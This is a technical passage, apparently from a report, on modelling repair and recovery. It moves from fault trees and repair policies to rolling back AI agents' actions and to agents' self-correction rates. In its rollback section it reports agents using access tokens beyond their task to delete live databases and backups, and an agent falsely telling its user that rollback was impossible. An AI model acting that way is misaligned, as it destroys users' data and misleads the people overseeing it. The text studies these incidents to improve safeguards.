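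The amount of repair work after a failure can depend on how functional dependency gates are defined. If a power supply fails, for example, Monti and colleagues model the parts that depend on it as unavailable only until the power returns. In some other versions the dependent parts fail too, and restoring the supply does not bring them back. With a single crew, those parts could then have to wait in a long queue for repair.

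These rules also matter for calculation, because a simulation needs exactly one probability for each possible next step. Monti and colleagues proved that their trees without spares meet this condition. In those trees, signals that arrive at the same moment can be processed in any order without changing the probabilities. They had no general proof for trees with spares, and instead used a program to check several configurations.

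### When a repair starts and what comes first

Codetta-Raiteri's repair box consists of a trigger event, a set of components to repair, and a repair policy. The trigger can be the failure of one component or of a whole subsystem. The policy specifies details such as the number of crews, the order of repairs, and whether other components can fail during the repair.

The thesis mostly uses a simple policy in which a single random repair time, with a constant rate, covers every failed component in the set. The policy doesn't limit the number of crews, and nothing else can fail until the repair ends. This is more like replacing a whole unit than having a crew work through a queue of repairs.

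How much repair helps can depend on which event triggers it. One of Codetta-Raiteri's examples is a computer with two repair boxes. The first restores the disks and their connection as soon as the computer loses access to them. The second restores one of two shared memories, but only after the computer has lost both.

| Hours of operation | Probability that disk access is down | Probability that shared memory is down |
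|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00016 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5,000 | 0.00016 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.00016 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The probability for the disks levels off because every failure leads to a repair, but for the shared memory it keeps rising because the first memory to fail stays broken until the second one fails too. The results imply an average repair time of about 100 hours. With that repair time and the same failure rates, repairing each memory as soon as it failed would hold the probability at about 10⁻¹¹, roughly 1/200 of its value at 10,000 hours. The memories in this computer are so reliable that the difference hardly affects the total.

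Analysts using these boxes have to choose a repair policy themselves and can compare policies only by building a model for each. In *Non deterministic Repairable Fault Trees for computing optimal repair strategy*, Beccuti, Codetta-Raiteri and colleagues calculate the best policy instead. They turn the tree into a Markov decision process, in which a controller chooses at each time step which repairs to start, within the limits of the crews and equipment available. Components then fail or return to service with fixed probabilities. The best policy makes system failure least likely, either at a given time or in the long run.

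The railway example shows why a fixed priority can be a poor choice. At hour 8 the system depends on P alone, since HVcab and S are both broken. If P fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, there is a 2% chance that it fails during the 20 hours of work on HVcab. Repairing S first would leave the system without a backup for only four hours, with a 0.4% chance that P fails in that time.

Beccuti and colleagues also distinguish observable failures from hidden ones. Only an observable failure can start a repair. A hidden failure goes unrepaired until it contributes to a larger, observable failure, as the first memory failure does in Codetta-Raiteri's computer.

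### Two units, one crew and some unnoticed failures

A system of two identical units shows how much hidden failures can matter. Both units run all the time, but the system needs only one. Each fails independently at a rate of 0.001 per hour, or once in 1,000 hours on average. The crew repairs a failed unit at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, so an average repair takes 10 hours.

Without repair, the first failure comes after 500 hours on average, because either unit can fail. The remaining unit then lasts another 1,000 hours on average, so the mean time to system failure is 1,500 hours.

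With repair, the crew has to finish before the second unit fails. It succeeds with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 0.99. Let T be the mean time to system failure when both units work, and T₁ the mean time when one has failed and the crew has started on it. Then

T = 500 + T₁,

T₁ = 1/0.101 + (0.1/0.101) × T.

The first term of T₁ is the average wait until either the repair ends or the second unit fails. Solving the two equations for a general failure rate λ and repair rate μ gives

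T = (3λ + μ) / (2λ²) = 0.103 / 0.000002 = 51,500 hours.

Repair lengthens the system's mean time to failure by a factor of 34. On average, the system goes from two working units to one about 100 times before it fails.

Now suppose that nobody notices 5% of first failures, so the crew never repairs them. After such a failure the other unit runs alone until it fails, 1,000 hours later on average. The first equation becomes

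T = 500 + 0.95 × T₁ + 0.05 × 1,000,

and T falls to about 9,400 hours. The unnoticed failures have removed more than four-fifths of the mean time to system failure. Faster repair cannot make up for this: even if the crew fixed every noticed failure instantly, T would be only 11,000 hours.

Even if only 1% of first failures go unnoticed, T is about 26,000 hours, half its value with perfect detection. The crew fails to finish in time after only about 1% of first failures, so another 1% that go unnoticed roughly doubles the number that lead to system failure.

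If routine checks revealed the unnoticed 5% of failures after 100 hours on average, instead of never, T would rise from 9,400 to about 35,700 hours.

The effect also depends on how long the system has to run.

| | No repair | Repair | Repair, 5% of first failures unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to system failure (hours) | 1,500 | 51,500 | 9,400 |
| Probability of system failure within 24 hours | 0.00056 | 0.00029 | 0.00031 |
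| Within 1,000 hours | 0.40 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Within a year | 0.9997 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Over 24 hours, the usual mission time in a nuclear PRA, repair only halves the probability of failure, and the unnoticed failures make almost no difference. The two units rarely both fail in so short a time, and when they do, the crew has often had only a few hours to work on the first. Over a year, the unnoticed failures raise the probability of failure from 0.16 to 0.60. The 34-fold gain in mean time greatly overstates the benefit of repair for a one-day mission.

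The number of crews does not affect any of these figures, because the system has already failed by the time two units need repair, but it does affect how long the system stays down afterward. If crews notice every failure, the system is down about 0.020% of the time over years of operation with one crew and 0.010% with two.

### The cost of a constant repair rate

The two-unit calculation assumes a constant repair rate, which has little effect on its result. The result depends on how likely the second unit is to fail during a repair. When repairs are short compared with the 1,000 hours that a unit lasts on average, that probability depends almost entirely on the average repair time. If every repair took exactly 10 hours, the mean time to system failure would be 51,250 hours instead of 51,500.

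A constant rate can cause large errors when harm follows at a set time, as in a station blackout. The table compares the national lognormal curves for grid and weather outages with exponential curves that have the same means, 3.57 and 44.49 hours.

| Hours | Grid, lognormal | Grid, constant rate | Weather, lognormal | Weather, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
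| 8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.019 | 0.0012 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Relative to the lognormal values, the constant rate underestimates the nonrecovery probability at 24 hours by a factor of about 16 for a grid outage and overestimates it by a factor of more than two for a weather outage.

The direction of the error depends on how the available time compares with the mean. For both grid and weather outages, the lognormal curve falls faster than the exponential at first and more slowly later. The curves cross soon after eight hours for grid outages but only after about five days for weather outages, because a few very long storms raise the mean. Twenty-four hours is therefore well past the crossing for grid outages but far short of it for weather outages.

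Matching the median instead of the mean does not solve the problem. For weather outages, a constant rate with the right median gives a nonrecovery probability of 0.07 at 24 hours, which is now too low. An analyst could choose a rate that gives the right probability at one available time, but it would be wrong at others, and a plant model needs probabilities at several times.

### Models that accept any repair curve

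Constant rates are popular because they simplify calculation. If every rate is constant, what happens next depends only on which components are working now. With any other distribution, the model must also track how long each repair has been under way.

Monti and colleagues give each component one clock for its next failure and one for its repair. When the crew starts work on a component, the model sets its repair clock to a randomly drawn repair time, and the component returns to service when the clock reaches zero. The repair times can follow any continuous distribution, including a lognormal or the Weibull that Bower and Schroeder fitted to generator repairs.

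Every repair that starts in this model eventually ends, so the fraction of failures that are never recovered needs to be modeled separately. An analyst could split a component's failures into two kinds and connect only one kind to the repair box. The 5% of failures that go unnoticed in the two-unit system would then have a failure clock, but the crew would never repair them.

The model also treats a repaired component as new, because it draws a new failure time after every repair. That is too optimistic for a hurried fix, or for a recovery that restores the function without correcting the fault. Budde and colleagues similarly draw a new failure time for a spare whenever it enters service, which they call a simplification. This ignores any wear from the spare's earlier periods in service.

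### Simulating rare failures

A model with these features is usually too complicated to solve exactly. The largest railway model that Budde and colleagues tested has 42 nodes but about 7 × 10⁷³ possible states. They estimate its results by simulating it many times with random failures and repairs.

Ordinary simulation is slow when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs at least 384/p runs. If p is one in 100 million, that means more than 38 billion runs, nearly all of which end without a failure.

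Budde and colleagues use importance splitting, which concentrates computing time on runs that are approaching system failure. They score each state for its closeness to failure and set thresholds on that score. When a run crosses a threshold, the program copies it, and each copy continues with its own random events. To keep the estimate unbiased, a failure in a copied run counts for less than one in an ordinary run.

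In another version of the method, the program estimates each stage separately. In the paper's illustration it makes five runs per stage. Two of five reach the first threshold, three of five go on from there to the second, and two of five then reach failure. The estimated probability is

2/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.096.

Each stage is common enough to estimate from a modest number of runs, even when the final product is very small.

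Budde and colleagues calculate the scores for importance splitting from the structure of the fault tree. Earlier users usually had to design them by hand. For the small railway tree, the formula adds one point if P has failed, one if S has failed and two if HVcab has failed, because HVcab's failure alone causes one input of the AND gate to fail. The system has failed when the score is four, and every repair lowers the score. Under a priority-AND gate, a failure in the wrong order also lowers the score.

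The scores do not reflect how often components fail or how fast the crew repairs them, which the program takes into account later, when it uses trial runs to place the thresholds. The scores affect the simulation's efficiency but do not bias the estimate.

Budde and colleagues tested the method on 26 trees from seven case studies, including a full version of the railway system. None of the case studies originally included repair, so the researchers added the repair boxes and chose the repair times themselves. The failure probabilities therefore do not apply to real equipment. The tests compare how precisely each kind of simulation estimates a result in a fixed computing time.

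The researchers calculated ten 95% confidence intervals for each tree and method. The table shows downtime, in hours per million hours, for three versions of an artificial system with one repair crew and two groups that have some components in common.

| Estimated downtime | Computing time | Average interval width, ordinary simulation | Average interval width, importance splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
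| 847 | 5 minutes | 140 | 124 |
| 19.4 | 30 minutes | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.47 | 3 hours | No result in 10 attempts | 0.18 (5 of 10 attempts) |

Splitting helps little for the least reliable version. For the second version, it nearly halves the width of the interval, and ordinary simulation would need about 3.6 times as long to produce an interval that narrow. For the most reliable version, ordinary simulation found nothing in three hours.

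The other case studies showed a similar pattern. Ordinary simulation stopped being competitive once the system was down for less than about 10 hours in every million. In one test with high-voltage cabinets, the probability of failure during the mission was about 0.00003. Only one attempt with ordinary simulation produced a complete interval, and that interval was very wide. Two versions of splitting gave a reasonable interval every time.

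For the most reliable systems, splitting usually gives narrower intervals than ordinary simulation. Budde and colleagues conclude that it always does, but it failed in half of the attempts on the hardest system in the table, and the average width excludes those attempts. One version, which sets the number of copies separately for each threshold, gave no result in most of the case studies. No version was best for every system, so an analyst with a new system would have to try several.

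## Rolling back an AI agent's actions

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It found an access token on the user's computer that covered the whole account at Railway, the company's cloud host, and used the token to delete a storage volume. The backups were on the same volume, so deleting it also deleted them, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

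In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes telling Railway within ten minutes and still having no answer more than 30 hours later. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reprints Crane's April 27 post saying that Railway had recovered the data. The deletion took seconds and PocketOS noticed it within minutes, but restoration took two to three days.

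Recovery was possible because Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data center failure, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab gives the host's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the command the agent used skipped this delay. Railway has since added the delay to the command.

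Other Railway customers got different answers. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer lost a volume through the same command, though there is no sign that an AI agent sent it. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Another customer, who had accidentally deleted the contents of a database, later asked Railway to recover the data as it had for PocketOS. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway answered that its safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume, which is a different kind of event. Whether a usable copy exists can therefore depend on which command destroyed the data.

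A user may also be wrong about whether recovery is possible, and so may give up on a rollback that would work. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to leave everything unchanged. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, as Fortune (2025) reports, but he tried one anyway and got the data back. The posts announcing the deletion and the recovery are both dated July 18, and LatestLY reprints the second. Replit had already documented that a rollback includes database changes, as The Stack points out.

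In two other cases from 2026, backups were incomplete or failed. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show in October. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a November case in which Claude deleted a year of lecture notes, but they were still on Dropbox.

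The success rate of rollback cannot be estimated from news stories, because reporters rarely cover a deletion that someone undoes in a minute. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched more systematically for public reports of recovery features in real use across 38 products that run AI agents. The search found 128 reports, counting at most one per feature per product. The user's work was recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback led to full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in 1 of 27.

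These counts are not failure rates either, as Hapuarachchi stresses. For 98 of the 128, the only evidence from users is issues on the software site GitHub, where people mostly write when something breaks. The reports are more useful for learning how rollback fails. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In another tool, Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

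### Three kinds of rollback

"Rollback" can mean restoring the agent's own memory, undoing a half-finished workflow, or reversing an effect in an outside system. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, draws this distinction and finds a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works (6%). That figure measures research attention, not what products offer; 34 of Hapuarachchi's 38 products document an undo feature.

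An agent's memory includes its context, which is the text the model reads before each step, and any notes it keeps for later tasks. Restoring the memory changes nothing outside the agent. If an agent deletes a folder and the software then restores only its context, the model will continue as if the folder were still there. If the agent had made a payment, it might pay again.

A workflow is a series of steps that belong together, such as reserving a flight, reserving a hotel and charging a card. If the hotel reservation fails, the flight stays reserved. Within one database, a program can group such steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But the database can't cancel a transaction once it is complete, and a transaction normally can't include other companies' systems. In either case, software has to cancel the finished steps one by one, a method called a saga.

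Whether an effect in an outside system can be reversed depends on what that system allows and what other people have done since. Three of the 12 research systems that Hapuarachchi examined had tested compensating actions for such effects, but none of the 38 products offered them. The two products that came closest only clean up their own records when a later step fails.

### Checkpoints, saved copies and compensating actions

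A checkpoint saves a whole state at one moment, for example the agent's context and every file in its workspace. Saving only what the next action will change, such as the text of one file or a value in a database, uses fewer resources. But this requires knowing beforehand what the action will change, which may be impossible if the agent runs a long script.

A compensating action needs no saved state, but it does not fully restore the earlier situation. A refund returns the money, but the payer has still gone without it for a time, and the recipient of a mistaken payment may refuse to give it back. A correction can follow a wrong message, but the reader may already have acted on the first one. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but an intruder keeps whatever they have already copied. In each case the action changed what someone else has or knows, and restoring a copy saved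 by the agent cannot reverse that.

Such actions leave no time for rollback, so any protection has to come before the action. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers identify irreversible actions before they deploy a changed agent, and control those actions more strictly. It also recommends that they test their rollback procedure and make sure it covers the agent's memory, settings and tool versions, since restoring an old prompt may not be enough.

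### Which actions an agent can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes by how recoverable their effects are. It covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely | 333 |
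| Restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without approval | 115 |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has recorded the prior state in full, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS's deletion did not meet the second condition, because only Railway could restore the data.

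Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are classified as irreversible and only 15% as restorable. These percentages count tools rather than actions, and an agent may edit a thousand files for every message it sends, so the share of irreversible actions could be much lower. The classifier also labels unrecognized tools as irreversible.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. About half of these ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft kept that label. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. An analyst who wanted to take recovery credit for rollback would rely on the restorable class, which had the least agreement.

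Saving the prior state can move an action into a safer class, but this rarely mattered in recorded runs. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on customer service and office tasks. Their software would have paused for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Saving the prior state of private files would have removed one of those pauses. Agents that mostly edit files would probably benefit more.

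### Undoing a change without erasing later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing a change works in practice. In the first experiment, an agent's tool edited a file, and in some versions a colleague then edited it too. They compared three ways of removing the agent's edit on four test files, and the results did not differ between files.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole old file | Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
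|---|---|---|---|
| No one edits the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No rollback, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | No rollback, colleague's work kept | No rollback, colleague's work kept |

Restoring the whole file always brings back the starting state, so this method would get a perfect score on a test that checked only for that state. But the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later work the rollback can erase.

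Databases had the same problem. Deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its starting state, but also deleted a row that someone had added in the meantime. In another test, the database's own rollback command could not reverse an update because the update had already taken effect. Restoring a saved copy of the old value did reverse it, as long as nobody had changed the same row since.

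In the experiments with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project as "commits", the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases, and the draft label for the commit tool was "restorable". But if the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi do not rule out that another method would work in these cases.

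Closing a browser tab can also destroy work, but the outcome depends on the browser, the editor and how the page saves drafts, so a single label for "close tab" cannot cover every case. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three browsers. When the page had saved every change to the computer, the full draft came back each time.

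The experiments do not measure how often recovery works. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test particular claims, used artificial files on a local machine, and never had two people editing at once. They also say they have no evidence that their system reduces harm in real use.

### Rollback as a way to finish tasks

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rollback helps agents complete more tasks. Its system saves the agent's context and workspace before each decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

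They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, the test software described the first requirement the work did not meet. A run failed if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with two OpenAI models.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
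| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Start over with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

AgentRewind did best with both models, though with the smaller one its lead over restarting could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests). On a separate set of 89 tasks, it completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting.

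One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog some image files, including six damaged on purpose. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that continued from there could not recreate them exactly. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its finished repairs to the library, and failed in all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the catalog step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

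Restoring only part of the state can be worse than not rolling back at all. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's context but not its files, it completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without a rollback. When they restored both but left out the note, it completed 51.2%, perhaps because it then repeated its mistakes.

The closest result to a recovery probability comes from 50 runs that had already failed. Zhuang and colleagues restarted each one twice from the same point, once with rollback and once without. The agent completed the task in 30% of the runs with rollback and 8% of those without. The other 70% of the rollback runs are censored observations, because the five-failure rule ended them. Some might have succeeded with more attempts, so 70% is not the fraction that would never recover.

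Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, take a similar approach but do not rely on the agent to notice that it is stuck. The same model also acts as a reviewer that checks progress at varying intervals and decides whether to roll back. If so, the system returns to the latest checkpoint that seems to avoid the problem. It keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but drops claims about the current state, which the rollback has made false.

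They tested this method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions that require tools. The baselines were an agent with no recovery method and four methods that use feedback, search or rollback. With three models, the method raised the average success rate by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points over the best baseline, to between 47% and 77%. It came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

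On the science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, rollback alone raised the agent's success rate only from 67.9% to 69.4%. Lessons without restored state raised it to 70.5%, and using both raised it to 76.8%. An older rollback method, GA-Rollback, did worse on average than no recovery method with two of the three models. It rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for the new method, so rolling back too readily may discard good work.

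Both studies measure completed tasks, not harm avoided. An agent could send a confidential file to the wrong person, roll back its workspace and finish the job, and the benchmark would count a success. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, and it does not restore certain files inside the workspace, including those that hold passwords. The gains are good evidence that rollback helps with mistakes in files and simulated worlds, but little evidence that it helps with payments, messages or deleted cloud databases.

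### Five conditions for a successful rollback

Rollback prevents harm only if someone or something notices the error (n), a usable saved state exists (s), the action is reversible (r), the restore works (w) and it finishes in time (t). If each letter stands for the probability of that condition given that the earlier ones hold, then

P(successful rollback) = n × s × r × w × t.

If all five probabilities were 0.9, their product would be 0.59 and the nonrecovery probability would be 0.41. An analyst who had tested only the restore command and found that it worked nine times in ten would estimate the nonrecovery probability at 0.10.

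The probabilities have to be conditional because one event can make several conditions fail at once. Suppose 95% of databases have a recent backup, but half of those backups are on the same volume as the data. After an agent deletes a database's volume, the chance that a recent backup remains is about 0.48, not 0.95. The same problem arises at a nuclear plant when a storm both cuts off the grid and damages the generators.

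| Condition | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error noticed | Zhuang and colleagues' test software reports every failed submission | How often and how soon anyone notices errors in real use |
| Saved state exists | 34 of 38 products document an undo feature | How often a usable state remained after a real error |
| Action reversible | Draft classes for 536 tools | Independent ratings, and how often agents use each tool |
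| Restore works | Small experiments, and public reports that over-represent failures | A success rate over all attempts |
| Finished in time | A few incidents such as PocketOS | Restore times and deadlines for many errors |

The 30% recovery in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment fills none of these gaps. The software had already reported the failure to the agent, the checkpoints were certain to exist, the tasks ran in a controlled workspace, and there was no deadline. The result also measures the restore and the agent's success on the rest of the task together.

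Companies could measure the last two conditions fairly cheaply by practicing restores. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a backup that nobody has restored as unverified, and takes users through a trial restore. Repeated trials would give a success rate and a set of restore times, from which an analyst could draw a nonrecovery curve. But restores may be easier in trials than in emergencies, since the staff are ready and know which backup to use. The NRC's models similarly use data from routine generator outages in place of data on repairs during a blackout, although the routine data probably overstate how long those repairs would take.

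Time matters in two ways, because the restore has to finish before the harm occurs and has to start before the saved state expires. PocketOS got its data back, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, too long for a rental business with customers waiting for their cars. Expiry is a problem for errors that nobody notices quickly. Suppose a host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and people notice deletions at a constant rate, after 24 hours on average. The share still unnoticed when the data expires is

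e^(−48/24) = 0.14.

If there is no other copy, the nonrecovery curve levels off at 0.14 or higher, however fast the restore is.

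## AI agents that correct their own errors

An agent can often fix a mistake without restoring a saved state, by noticing the problem and trying something else. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces, or step-by-step records of agents at work. They found 1,403 errors and counted 725 as recovered.

In one trace, an agent was looking for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the field for the departure airport, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognized the mistake at step 5 and reopened the Delta site at step 8, five steps after the error began.

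### Labeling errors and recoveries

The labels mark up to three points for each error. Onset is the first step where the error appears. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or tries to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the trace shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. A workaround counts as recovery. Failed fixes count as part of the same error, but an error that comes back after a recovery counts as a new one.

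An agent can recover without recognizing the error. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the trace shows no separate moment of recognition. For example, an agent may keep switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labeled the traces independently. Three researchers then checked every label against the trace. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and agreed on new labels. They could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, so they may have accepted mistakes they would not have made themselves.

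Labels for when an agent's error began and ended are hard to get right. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had two models sort agents' runs by type of behavior, and the two agreed on only 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when they just compared the final answer with the correct one. Deciding when an error began and ended is closer to sorting runs by behavior than to checking a final answer.

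### How often agents recovered

Agents built on three models attempted the desktop tasks in ReInBench, which include editing documents and spreadsheets, browsing, and working across several applications. A fourth agent, using GPT-5, attempted the web tasks, which come from a separate set. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Model and tasks | Traces | Errors | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 traces |
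|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| All desktop | 986 | 1,202 | 54.8% | 55 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from the largest share of its errors, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer unrecovered because it made fewer errors overall. A risk estimate therefore needs both the frequency of errors and the share recovered, just as an estimate for a nuclear plant needs both the frequency of grid outages and the nonrecovery curve. The desktop average depends heavily on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made almost half of the errors.

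The web agent used a different model and different software, so the lower share for web tasks does not show that websites are harder to recover on. The labelers also counted a recovery only if the trace showed one, and the web traces contain no screenshots, which left less evidence that a page had returned to the right state.

Small models appear to recover much less often. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a stronger model judge the runs of Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use. About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of the erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any. This counts each erroneous step separately, whereas ReInBench may group several steps into one error, so the 18.7% is not strictly comparable with the 54.8%. Training aimed at recovery raised the step recovery rate by only 2.5 percentage points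 over a standard training method.

An analyst also cannot infer a recovery rate from a model's performance on fresh tasks. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents in the middle of runs that have already failed, and the results differ markedly from those on fresh tasks. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh terminal tasks but much better when it had to recover.

### The nonrecovery curve for an agent

These results can be turned into a nonrecovery curve measured in steps. Let p be the share of errors that recover within the trace, and F(n) the share of those recoveries that take n steps or fewer. The probability that an error is still unrecovered after n steps is

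S(n) = 1 − p × F(n).

Among the recovered errors, the median time from onset to recovery was two steps for desktop tasks and three for web tasks. The longest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Beyond the longest recovery for each type of task, F(n) is 1 and the nonrecovery curve stays at 1 − p.

| Steps since onset | Desktop | Web |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Median recovery time (2 and 3 steps) | 0.73 | 0.84 |
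| Longest recovery time (78 and 48 steps) | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Roughly 73% of desktop errors have still not recovered after two steps. The median recovery time of two steps describes only the 54.8% of errors that recovered, and half of 54.8% is about 27%. The share not yet recovered may be a little lower than 73%, because more than half of the recoveries may have taken two steps or fewer. The timing also comes from only 600 of the 659 recovered desktop errors, since the others had no clear start or end. If all 59 of those took more than two steps, the share could be as high as 75%.

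On the ReInBench curve, the nonrecovery probability after ten steps is at least 0.45. This is about 14 times as high as the 0.03 calculated from the median for all errors with a constant recovery rate, which would mean that half of the remaining errors recover every two steps.

The national curves for grid outages keep falling toward zero because power came back after every outage in the record. Nearly half of the desktop errors do not recover within the trace, so the level at which their curve flattens matters more than its shape before that point. A desktop error has a 55% chance of recovering within the trace at onset, but at most about a 40% chance if it is still there after two steps.

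Agents are also more likely to recover from some errors than others, and this can be partly predicted. Duan and colleagues trained a program called ReCoF to predict, when an error begins, whether the agent will recover, using the task and up to five recent steps. They tested it on 238 desktop errors. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 70% of the errors ReCoF predicted would persist did so, compared with about 21% of the others (calculated from the published scores). A single plateau of 0.45 therefore averages over errors with very different chances of recovery.

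### When the trace ends too soon

The agents had not recovered from the other 678 errors when their traces ended. If an agent makes an error three steps before its step limit, it has only three steps to fix it. An error still unrepaired at the limit is a censored observation, because the agent might have recovered with more steps. But if the trace ended because the agent declared the task finished, a higher limit would have made no difference.

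A made-up example shows how much this distinction can matter. Suppose agents make 100 errors and recover from 40 of them after two steps. The traces of another 30 errors end after five steps. Agents recover from 10 of the remaining 30 after ten steps and never recover from the other 20. Simple counting gives 50 recoveries, so the curve levels off at 0.50.

If the 30 traces ended at a step limit, the analyst should calculate each drop in the curve from the errors still under observation at that point. The curve falls to 0.60 after two steps and then, after ten steps, to

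0.60 × (1 − 10/30) = 0.40.

This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the errors that dropped out would have recovered as often as those that stayed. If the agents had declared their tasks finished, that assumption is wrong and 0.50 is the right value.

The formula for S(n) uses simple counting, so its plateau of 0.45 is an upper estimate of the never-recovered fraction for these agents and tasks. Censoring also probably makes the recorded recovery times too short, because a slow recovery is more likely than a fast one to run past the end of a trace. ReInBench records the onset of each error, so an analyst could work out how long each unrecovered error was observed and why its trace ended.

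### From steps to harm

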